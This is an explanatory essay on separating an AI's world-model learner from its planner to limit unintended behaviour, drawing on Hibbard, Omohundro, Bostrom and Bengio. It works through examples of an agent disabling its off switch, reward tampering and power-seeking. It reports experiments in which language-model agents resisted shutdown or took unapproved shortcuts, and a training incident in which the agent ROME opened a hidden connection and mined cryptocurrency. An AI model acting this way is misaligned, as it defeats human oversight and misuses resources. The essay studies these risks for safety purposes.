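# Two-stage AI agents: learning a world model first and choosing actions second, to limit unintended behaviour

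## Planning agents and the unintended actions they take

One part of a two-stage AI agent learns how the world works from a record of past observations, and the other uses that knowledge to decide what to do. Researchers who favour the split hope it will keep a capable system from doing things its designers never intended, such as seizing computers or blocking its own shutdown. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out the design mathematically in his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI and Koen Holtman's counterfactual planners use the same split in different ways, as do many current systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

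The trouble comes mostly from the part that acts, so that is the place to begin.

### Three formulas and a machine that computes pi

In Hibbard's framework, the agent sends an action to its environment at each time step, and the environment returns an observation. Both come from finite sets. The *history* h is the record of all actions and observations so far. Adding an action a gives the history ha, and adding the resulting observation o gives hao.

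The agent's actions depend on its *world model*, its *utility function* and its *discount factor*. The world model supplies ρ(o | ha), the probability of observing o if the agent takes action a after history h. The utility function u gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Utility one step away is multiplied by γ, and utility two steps away by γ². In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) compares this to a dollar of profit next year being worth less than a dollar now.

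Suppose a machine's utility is 1 at each step when a new digit of pi appears on its screen and 0 otherwise. It has two actions. *Compute* normally produces a digit, but the world model assigns a 20% chance at each computing step that an operator uses the off switch before the digit appears, leaving the screen blank for good. *Disable* cuts the wire to the switch, which takes one step, produces no digit and always works. After that, computing never fails. Let γ be 0.9.

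The first formula gives the value of a history:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha)

The value of a history is its current utility plus γ times the value of the best next action. Once the machine has cut the wire, a digit appears at every step, so computing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total.

The second gives the value of an action:

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

This is an average over the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities under the world model. For *compute*, the reply has an 80% chance of being a digit, which is valued together with everything that can follow it, and a 20% chance of being a blank screen, which is worth nothing.

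The last formula is the rule for acting:

π(h) = argmax_a v(ha)

The agent takes the action with the highest value. Hibbard compares the calculation to a chess game, in which the agent's best move is followed by the environment's reply, the agent's next best move and so on down a branching tree.

*Disable* yields no immediate reward but leads to a future worth 10 one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. *Compute* has a 0.8 probability of yielding a digit worth 1, plus the discounted value of the best next action. That action is again *disable*, worth 9, so the value of *compute* is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 9) = 7.28. The machine therefore chooses *disable*, the higher-valued action, and cuts the wire.

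A more short-sighted machine would choose *compute* instead. With γ at 0.5, *compute* is worth 1.33 and *disable* only 1. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that affect the planner's choice, and lowering γ to 0.5 reduces it from ten to two.

The example represents being off as an endless blank screen, which is slightly inaccurate. The formulas assume that the agent goes on acting forever, and Hibbard concedes that they cannot represent its death or incapacity.

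### Why the wire gets cut

The machine's utility function has no term for the switch or the operator. The machine cuts the wire because futures with a working off switch contain fewer digits on average. Cutting the wire is an *unintended instrumental action*, which is an action that the designers did not want and that the planner takes because it helps to maximise the utility function.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems of any design would show such tendencies unless something explicitly counteracted them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he works through his standard example, a robot that gets utility from winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing the unplugging raises its expected utility. If the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist raises expected utility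 further, because the utility function puts no negative weight on murder. Extra computing power and money would help the robot win more games, so it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea into a thesis he called *instrumental convergence*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because these aims improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. In his extreme case, a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself,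 and human beings are both a possible threat and a supply of matter. A modest goal does not obviously solve the problem, because an agent built to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check its count, as long as no other action offered higher expected utility.

Hibbard accepts the danger but objects to Omohundro's term "drives" and Bostrom's term "instrumental goals". His own framework contains only a utility function, a world model and actions that maximise discounted utility, so an agent in it cannot have a separate urge to survive that conflicts with its utility function. He argues that a different framework would not easily allow such an urge either, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any preferences satisfying a few consistency axioms can be expressed as a utility function. Bostrom himself dislikes the word "drive", and remarks that people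 have instrumental reasons to file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

This distinction affects how designers can prevent the behaviour. They would have to find and suppress a survival drive if the agent had one. But if cutting the wire is just an action, what matters is whether it raises the utility function, and the remedy is a better utility function. A utility function that rises with human health and well-being gives the planner no reason to take resources from people when the loss would make them worse off.

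### How strong is the argument?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual argument is too quick to infer "agents will do it" from "this would help with the goal". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would further require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same reasoning to off switches. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with its goals taken together, if they include respect for human preferences.

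Because histories record actions, the pi machine's utility function can give less credit for digits that appear after the machine has cut the wire. If each of those digits is worth 0.3 instead of 1, cutting the wire has a value of 2.7 and leaving it alone has a value of about 2.86, so the machine keeps computing. Thorstad is therefore right that a planner need not resist shutdown, but somebody had to think of the wire to penalise cutting it. A planner searches every action its world model covers, including those that no designer thought to penalise, and a utility function for chess or pi penalises none of them.

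Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an expected-utility maximiser would do if its utility function were drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. However, the claim may have limited predictive use, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are also the agents that worry people most.

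Tests on language-model agents cannot settle the matter, because nobody built those agents to apply the argmax rule, but they do show whether usefulness affects behaviour. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless cut its use by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference on average. The paper reports no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The effect is in the direction Omohundro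 and Bostrom would predict, but it is small and varies greatly between models.

Shutdown experiments are harder to interpret. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working through a shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. Much of the apparent resistance may have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

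### Cheating on the measure

A planner can also go wrong through *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the mechanism that produces or records its reward. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess program with an internal register of games won. If the program's utility is the number in the register, the easiest way to raise it is to increase the number directly, without playing chess.

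*Self-delusion* is when an agent tampers with its own observations so that utility looks high whatever the state of the world. Hibbard compares it to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward centres and passed up food to the point of starvation.

An agent whose utility depends on human satisfaction can also alter people so that they are easier to please. Hibbard's first proposal, from 2001, would have rewarded AI systems for signs of happiness in human faces, voices and body language. He later acknowledged that such a system might alter people to get more of those signs.

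### The circular problem

People object to nearly everything on this list of misbehaviour, so an obvious remedy is to build human values into the utility function, but people cannot write their values down accurately. For this claim, Hibbard relies on a survey of the psychological literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Helm. In one experiment from the survey, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred that one.

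Hibbard's alternative comes from machine translation, where programs that followed linguists' handwritten rules translated badly and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. Perhaps a program could learn human values the same way, by observing a great many people. But this creates what Hibbard calls a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning anything so complicated takes a powerful learner, and a powerful agent is safe only if it already has the values it is supposed to learn.

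His solution is to remove the action-choosing formulas from the learner. This leaves the *model learner*, which he writes as π_model in the book and π6 in the 2012 paper. It receives a recorded history, h_m, and selects the program that best explains it. Its only action is to report that program as the world model. The history still has to contain actions, or the model would not capture how the world responds to them. Separate, weaker *surrogate agents* therefore talk with people and supply the actions. The *planner*, π_act or πm, then asks the simulated people inside the world model how they value possible futures, builds a utility function from their answers and applies the three formulas.

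### What is different about training by reward

In end-to-end reward training, a single network maps observations to actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the whole network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. What the network has learned about the world and any goals it has acquired are stored in the same weights, and reward has shaped both. The network also has to act to learn.

That last feature can cause trouble during training, long before release. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent, by reinforcement learning, the standard form of training by reward. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers traced it to the agent's own tool use. Without being prompted to do either, ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The developers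 call these actions "instrumental side effects", which may be too strong, since the tasks did not require mining and it is unclear whether mining raised the reward at all.

Hibbard's model learner has no such opportunity, because it only fits a model to an existing record. Designers can also run the finished world model before any planner uses it, although Hibbard does not expect people to understand human behaviour by inspecting the model's workings.

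Separating the world model from the planner does not guarantee a good utility function. In Hibbard's framework, a reinforcement-learning agent is one whose utility is the latest reward it observes, and such an agent can tamper with its reward even if its world model is fully separate. His formal safety result covers only the model learner. He gives reasons to expect better behaviour from the planner, but says he has no proof that it avoids every unintended action.

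## The first stage: a learner that only explains past observations

Hibbard's model learner consists of one formula. Given the recorded history h_m, it returns

λ(h_m) = argmax_q P(h_m | q) · ρ(q)

Here q is any program that could serve as a world model by taking in actions and putting out observations. P(h_m | q) is the probability that q would have produced the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The other factor, ρ(q), is the *prior*, the probability q has before anyone looks at the record. The learner multiplies the two numbers for every program and reports the program with the highest product.

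The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The theorem gives the probability of q given the history as P(h_m | q) · ρ(q) divided by P(h_m), the overall probability of the history. Since P(h_m) is the same for every program, leaving it out does not change which program is selected. λ(h_m) is therefore the single most probable program given the history and the prior.

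### Why short programs get a head start

The candidates are programs that have a fixed amount of memory and may use random numbers. In his book, Hibbard suggests writing them in an ordinary programming language without functions that call themselves, and setting the number of times each loop repeats before it starts, so that no program runs forever. He justifies the restriction by citing Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits of information, which means a finite program could in principle describe it.

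The prior depends only on the program's length. If |q| is the number of bits in the program, then ρ(q) = 4^(−|q|), so each extra bit divides the prior by four. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the priors for length n add up to at most 2^(−n), and the total over all lengths is at most 1, as it must be for probabilities. If each string had a prior of 2^(−n) instead, the priors for each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The book can use a prior of 2^(−|q|) because its programming language is *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so there are fewer valid programs of each length.

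Without a penalty for length, no program could score higher than one that stored the record and played it back. That program would assign the history probability 1 but be useless for predicting anything else. The penalty is a form of Occam's razor. Hibbard reasons that a program becomes shorter when it covers many observations with one rule, so a search for short programs is also a search for something like scientific laws. Such laws should also hold for observations outside the record.

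### An example with three observations

Hibbard illustrates P(h | q) with the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), in which the agent took action a and observed 1, took a again and observed 0, then took b and observed 1. One candidate program ignores the actions, has no memory, and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces these observations with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A lookup table that outputs 1, then 0, then 1 produces them with probability 1.

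Hibbard gives no lengths for these programs, so this example assumes 10 bits for the random program and 12 for the table, though real programs would be much longer. The table's two extra bits make its prior 16 times smaller, so the random program wins by 0.128 × 16, or about 2.05 to 1. If the random program took 11 bits, its prior would be only four times the table's. The ratio would then be 0.128 × 4, or 0.512, and the table would win by nearly 2 to 1.

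With so little data, the choice of prior matters as much as the record. With the same lengths of 10 and 12 bits but a prior of 2^(−|q|), the posterior would favour the table.

A program can also fit the history better and still rank lower because it is longer. Another example in the book is a program with two internal states, whose output depends on its current state and on the action. It can produce the same history by two routes through its states, with probabilities of 0.024 and 0.2, so it gives the history a total probability of 0.224. That is 1.75 times the simpler program's 0.128, but each extra bit of length divides a program's weight by four. The two-state program would therefore rank below the simpler one if it were even one bit longer, and it almost certainly would be, since it has to store a table of transition probabilities.

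If the learner chooses the simple program, the planner gets a world model in which actions have no effect. One instance of action b in the history is hardly enough to tell whether that model is right, so Hibbard wants surrogate agents to fill the history with many actions.

### What a longer history changes

A lookup table has to grow with the record, while a program that states a rule can stay the same length. Suppose each new observation adds one bit to the table, and the next ten observations are eight 1s and two 0s. The table's prior falls by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, while the random program's probability of explaining the record falls by a factor of only about 149. The 11-bit version, which was nearly 2 times less probable than the table after three observations, is now about 3,600 times more probable.

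More data can also lead the learner to favour more complicated programs. A program 20 bits longer than another starts with a prior about a trillion times smaller. But if it assigns each observation 1.2 times the probability that the shorter program does, on average, it becomes the more probable of the two after about 152 observations.

Hibbard shows that the learner may never find the true program, meaning the one that generates the observations. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a shorter program gives exactly the same probabilities and the learner always prefers it. It is worse when an unlucky early stretch of history favours a wrong program. If the conditions of that stretch never recur, later data may never correct the mistake.

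Hibbard does prove a weaker result. Suppose the actions are random, and the programs under consideration all settle into a single set of states that they keep revisiting. Then, as the history grows, the learned program and the true one come to behave very similarly, even if they are different programs. There is little reason to expect the second condition to hold in human history, where a war or an epidemic can permanently change later events. Hibbard also says that convergence on a true model of the whole environment would be too slow to matter in practice.

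### A finite search that nobody could run

There are infinitely many programs, so it is not obvious that the learner can ever finish comparing them. Hibbard's first proposition in the 2012 paper is that it can. The proof uses the lookup table as a benchmark:

1. For any finite history, someone can write a lookup table that reproduces it exactly. Call its length n bits.
2. The table explains the history with probability 1, so its score is 1 × 4^(−n).
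3. A program longer than n bits has a prior below 4^(−n). Since it cannot explain the history with a probability above 1, its score is lower than the table's.
4. The winner is therefore at most n bits long, and there are only finitely many programs of that length.

In the example, the table is 12 bits long, so the learner has to check at most 8,190 bit strings. It can calculate each valid program's score exactly, because a program with finite memory has only finitely many routes through its states.

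The table grows with the history, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings to search. At one bit per observation, a history of 1,000 observations requires searching more than 10^300 strings. By comparison, Lloyd's limit for the information in the observable universe is 10^120 bits. A record of many people talking to surrogate agents would contain far more than 1,000 observations.

Hibbard accepts that any real system would have to approximate. He suggests giving the programming language built-in functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes. A program's length would include the call to such a function but not the function's definition, so programs that use established science would become shorter and easier to find. This seems sensible, but it builds the designers' beliefs into the prior, which would favour programs that use a built-in theory even if that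 theory is wrong.

### One program or all of them

Hibbard's design is a simplified version of *universal AI*, a mathematical ideal developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter's agent keeps every program that reproduces the record, gives each a weight of 2^(−|q|), and predicts by adding up the weights. These programs run on an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and no general method can tell whether such a program will ever finish, so the agent's predictions cannot be computed even with unlimited time. Hibbard avoids this problem by limiting memory and keeping only the best program. He also gives a formula that adds up all the finite programs. A finite computation could approximate this infinite sum as closely as desired, but could not compute it exactly.

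Keeping only one program can greatly increase the total prediction error. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compared the mixture with the single best program for a predictor that sees one symbol at a time and updates after each. If the true program is among the candidates and has prior weight w, both methods converge on the right predictions. The mixture's total expected squared error over an unlimited future is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for the single best program is 21/w. If w is 4^(−10), or about one in a million, the bounds are roughly 14 and 22 million.

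These are upper bounds, not typical errors, but Poland and Hutter also show that in general the higher bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In one of their examples, the true sequence is all 1s, and rival programs switch permanently to 0s at different steps. If there are 100 programs in total, with equal priors, only one predicts a 0 at the first step, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1%. A learner like Hibbard's has to pick one of the 100 tied programs, and it will predict the next symbol with complete certainty whichever it picks.

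In practice the difference may be smaller. For a simple family of biased coins, the single-program method also has a large total error, but Poland and Hutter describe it as tolerable because the error at each step shrinks steadily. They also note that choosing one model usually takes less computation and is already common in machine learning. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty is roughly the same method.

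For safety, the main drawback of relying on a single theory is overconfidence. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to keep the full *Bayesian posterior*, which weights every theory in proportion to its prior times its fit to the data. As in Hibbard's design, the prior falls exponentially with the theory's length. The paper proposing Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), considers two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Choosing one would be arbitrary and could hide the danger, so the system should average over both.

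The point also holds when the explanations are not quite equal. In the three-step example, the random program is favoured over the table by 2.05 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, their posterior probabilities would be 67% and 33%. Suppose two world models had those same probabilities, and an action was harmless according to the more likely model but disastrous according to the other. A planner using λ(h_m) would assign the action no risk, while one using the full posterior would assign it a 33% chance of disaster.

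Giving a planner the full posterior is therefore safer, but the posterior is harder to obtain. Nobody can list every theory and average over them, so the proposal is to train neural networks to approximate that average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains and had not yet shown that they scale.

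### The argument that the learner does nothing else

Hibbard's second proposition is that the model learner will report λ(h_m) accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions. "Accurately" means that the learner reports the program that scored highest, which may still describe the world poorly.

The proof treats the learner as if it were an agent whose utility is the score P(h_m | q) · ρ(q) and whose only action is to report a program. Nothing except an honest report can raise this score, because the formula has no discount factor or future steps and only compares programs against a finished record. The machine that computed pi, by contrast, cut the wire to its off switch because this led to more digits later.

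Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The score depends only on the history h_m and the program q.
2. The history is complete before the learner reports.
3. The learner does not compute the effects of its report.
4. Nothing else in the system is optimising.

The learner therefore cannot gain from a false report or any other action. The first three premises are explicit in the proof, and the fourth is implicit.

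All four are true of Hibbard's learner. Its formula refers only to h_m and q, takes a finished history as input, and leaves out the equations an agent would use to predict and choose. The formula has only one argmax, so nothing else in it could be optimising. Hibbard says the result may seem obvious but is worth proving because unintended behaviour is so subtle.

A physical machine can only approximate the formula, so the premises become assumptions about how people build and run the machine. One premise is that the score depends only on the history and the program. Engineers would replace the impossible search with some kind of training, which involves decisions that the formula leaves out, such as which finished models to keep. If a company keeps the models whose past forecasts led to higher sales, it is selecting models by the effects of their forecasts, even if the training software never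 measures those effects.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a requirement they call consequence-invariance. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and the results of using a predictor must not affect its training or the choice of later predictors.

Operators can more easily ensure that the history is complete before the report, because they can freeze the record. But if they run the learner again later, the new record may include people's reactions to the first model. The first report would then have partly shaped the second record, even though each record was complete before its own report. Announced predictions can affect later data in the same way.

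The learner is assumed not to compute the effects of its report, but the program it reports might well be able to predict them. Hibbard concedes that the history may contain enough information to predict how people will use the model, and a good model of the world would presumably cover the laboratory where the learner runs. The learner is safe because no such prediction enters the score. If consequences did affect which models survived, a lack of foresight would not be enough protection, because repeated trial and error could favour influential reports even if nothing had predicted their influence.

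The assumption most at risk is that nothing else is optimising. Extra computers only make an exhaustive search faster, because it finds the same winning program in the end. But an approximate search with a deadline would usually find a higher-scoring program if it had more processors, so acquiring computing power becomes useful again, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot. This is dangerous only if some part of the search can choose actions to improve the score. A fixed procedure cannot, but engineers might give the job to an AI agent with network access. ROME, the agent that diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, had such access during its training. A trained world model might also contain an inner optimiser, a goal-directed search process that nobody designed.

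*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that approximation also leaves some freedom in the Scientist AI's output. If training reached its exact optimum, each question would have one correct probability, leaving no room for an answer intended to influence the world. Real training stops short of the optimum, and many different networks can get roughly equally close to it. The training objective does not determine which one the designers get.

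Bengio and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a predictor that causes serious harm when deployed behind a guardrail, a check that withholds answers judged too risky. The first assumption is that such harm would take many coordinated errors, with the predictor underestimating the danger across many questions. Predictors that make exactly those errors should be very rare among all possible predictors. The second is that training does not steer towards these rare predictors, which consequence-invariance is supposed to make plausible.

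This argument covers imperfect learners, which Hibbard's proof does not, but its conclusion is a probability that depends on how rare dangerous predictors are. It also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The software component that would label each statement in the data as either a fact or somebody's claim exists only as a list of requirements.

Hibbard proved that a certain calculation is harmless, while Bengio and colleagues are arguing about the machines that might approximate it.

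### How the proposal came about and what became of it

In the months before the 2012 paper, Hibbard debated AI safety in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied risks from advanced AI. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn human values. Those values are part of the world, so an accurate world model would include them. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A machine might understand what people want and still pursue something else. He compared getting the first superintelligent machine to learn human values and act on them to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

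Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution and said he would publish one if he had it. The two-stage design does at least respond to Muehlhauser's objection, because the learner needs only the capability, and the planner's utility function supplies the motivation later. The paper thanks Muehlhauser for helpful discussions.

Hibbard's paper won the Singularity Institute's $1,000 Turing Prize at AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Oxford in December 2012. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the prize was for the best paper there, or at a companion event, on safe architectures or goals for such systems. The institute also made Hibbard a research associate. *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012) reports that Hibbard compared his work to the study of climate change, saying he was trying to understand the unintended consequences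 of AI rather than create it, which he expected large organisations to do.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, says the 2012 paper "has since been largely forgotten". He wrote the article after the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control, and he took the book's similarity to his own ideas as "a form of vindication". Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard matches each principle to his design. For the initial uncertainty, he points to the system's ignorance of people's preferences before the first stage has finished. He considers it a weakness that the 2012 paper did not mention inverse reinforcement learning, an existing line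 of research on inferring preferences from behaviour.

The match is weakest on uncertainty. Russell advises always leaving some probability, however small, for any logically possible preferences. Hibbard says that his agent does this "using Bayesian logic". The prior does give every program some probability, but the learner then returns a single program and discards the others, along with whatever they implied about what people want. Since the chosen program is allowed to be random, it could itself contain a range of possible preferences for each person, but the formula doesn't require this.

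## Learning the effects of actions without acting

A model learner can learn to predict the weather by passive observation, but a planner also needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. The model learner has to supply that knowledge without acting.

### One surrogate for each person

Hibbard has surrogate agents act in place of the model learner. In the 2012 paper, he asks for many "safe, human-level" agents that work independently of the model learner and of each other. His later book assigns each agent to one person. The model learner observes the agents' conversations, and how people interact with each other and with physical objects, for a period its designers choose.

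To explain why this should be safe, Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion and connects all the companions to one server. The server learns who influences whom and which ideas will spread. Its model of society is too complicated for any human to follow, so the chief executive gives up and tells the server to maximise profits. The danger comes from combining such a model with the power to act. Each surrogate learns about only one person and never communicates with other surrogates, so it can't build a model of society. The model learner builds one but can't act on it.

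This solution is partly circular, because the split was meant to solve the chicken-and-egg problem, but the first stage can't begin without many safe human-level agents. Making those safe is presumably easier than making a superhuman agent safe, since people can follow more of what they do. But a human-level agent could still deceive the person it talks to, even without a theory of society.

Keeping the surrogates apart is also difficult. People talk to each other, so they can pass information from one surrogate to another. A surrogate built today would probably run on a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, so it would have a good deal of information about society before its first conversation.

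Even with harmless surrogates, a powerful planner could do things that no surrogate ever did, so the record would not show their effects. Conversations can show how someone reacts to bad news, but not how a city reacts to a month without electricity. A program that contains the laws of mechanics works for large objects even if the record has only small ones, and Hibbard's preference for short programs favours such laws, but nobody has comparable laws for societies. Any particular long plan is also rare in the data. If surrogates choose at random between two actions, a given sequence of 30 turns up about once in a billion attempts. Outside the record the model has to extrapolate, and a planner searching for the best plan may choose the one whose results the model overestimates most.

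### Observation and intervention

The learner can also misjudge actions that do appear in the record. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
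| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

The drug saves lives in both groups, yet 41% of treated patients die, compared with 22% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were in greater danger to begin with. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies, so treatment is correlated with death.

The overall percentages correctly describe how often treated and untreated patients die when doctors choose whom to treat. But a planner needs to know the effect of an *intervention*, meaning what happens if it decides the treatment itself, whatever the patient's condition. Treating everyone would lead to 50 deaths among the severe cases and 5 among the mild ones, or 27.5% of all patients. Treating nobody would lead to 70 and 10 deaths, or 40%. A planner that relied on the overall percentages would withhold the drug from everyone, and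 25 more people would die than if it had treated them all.

Hibbard's learner would make this mistake if surrogates handed out the drug and the history left out what they could see of each patient's condition. A program with the misleading rates of 41% and 22% assigns these 200 outcomes a probability about 100,000 times higher than a program with the true effects, 27.5% and 40%, does. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the factor grows to about 10^50. Hibbard's proof still holds, because the learner reports the program with the highest score.

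If the history includes severity, the learner can recover the drug's true effect by estimating the death rates within each severity group and weighting the groups by size, as in the calculation above. Both groups must contain treated and untreated patients, though. If every severe patient had received the drug, the record would contain no evidence about severe patients without it. The history must also include anything else that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and the data alone can't confirm that it does. Surrogates have an advantage over doctors here because they are software, so designers can save every input they received before choosing.

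Randomising the treatment works even if nobody measures severity. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, about half of each severity group receives it, and the death rates come out near 27.5% with the drug and 40% without it. However, some patients go without a drug that would have saved them. Designers could let surrogates choose at random what to say next, but nobody would let them randomise actions that could cause blackouts or wars.

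If the choice of who got the drug depended on severity and the record omits severity, more data of the same kind won't help determine the drug's effect. A hospital that gave a harmful drug at random could produce the same totals of 41 and 22 deaths, so the record is consistent with either a harmful drug or one that saves lives.

### What current systems learn from records

People can do the surrogates' job, and most current systems of this kind learn from recordings of people. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that was trained in two steps. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a compressed description of what was missing. They then froze that network and trained another, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video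 of a robot arm steered by people using remote control. This second network learned, without any rewards, to predict how the description of a scene changes after a given movement.

The researchers added a planner only after that. Given a picture of the goal, it samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and narrows the search around the best ones over ten rounds. It then moves the arm and plans again.

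Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and moved the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. For the pick-and-place tasks, it also received two pictures of intermediate steps. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. They found a workable camera position by trial and error.

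Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took on a much longer task in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors, without interacting with the game during training. Once it could predict the game, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

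The diamond rate is a poor measure of how well AI can now play Minecraft, because AI agents had beaten the whole game by October 2026, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026). Dreamer 4 is relevant here because it learned such long sequences of actions without acting in the real game.

The model also needed few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours of it. This version gained 85% or all of the improvement that came from having every action, depending on the measure of image quality. In another test, they supplied actions only from the game's ordinary world. The model still gained about 76% to 80% of the improvement in two worlds that looked very different and that it had seen only on video. This is encouraging for Hibbard's design because surrogates might need to supply only a small part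 of the history.

Dreamer 4's designers had to guard against a version of the drug problem. Players who set out to find diamonds find more of them, so a world model given the player's task might predict a diamond because of the task rather than the actions. Hafner and colleagues therefore stop information about the task from reaching the model's predictions. Half of their later training data is successful play, and they don't train the model's predictions on that half because doing so would make the predictions too optimistic.

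Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, may have learned what usually follows an action rather than what the action causes. When a person placed a few blocks in its simulated world, large structures appeared that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis not having learned the game's rules well. But a model that had learned only what usually follows would also produce such structures, because players who place a few blocks are often in the middle of building something.

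Dreamer 4 separates the two stages less than Hibbard does. A single network both predicts and acts, and one phase of training adjusts its weights for both tasks.

### More data, and what it leaves out

Later systems have learned from far more data. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter successor to V-JEPA 2-AC. Its data came from 12 kinds of robot and included 15,022 hours of video, covering 6,692 hours of recorded activity. Given only a picture of the final goal, it grasped an object in 67% of trials on a real arm, lifted one in 50%, and picked up and placed one in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher success rate at picking up and placing objects, but it was also given the intermediate pictures.

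In simulation, RoboJEPA models learned skills in a consistent order as the researchers used more computing power for training. They first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and last to push an object towards a target. No model managed the last task with less than about 10^22 arithmetic operations of training.

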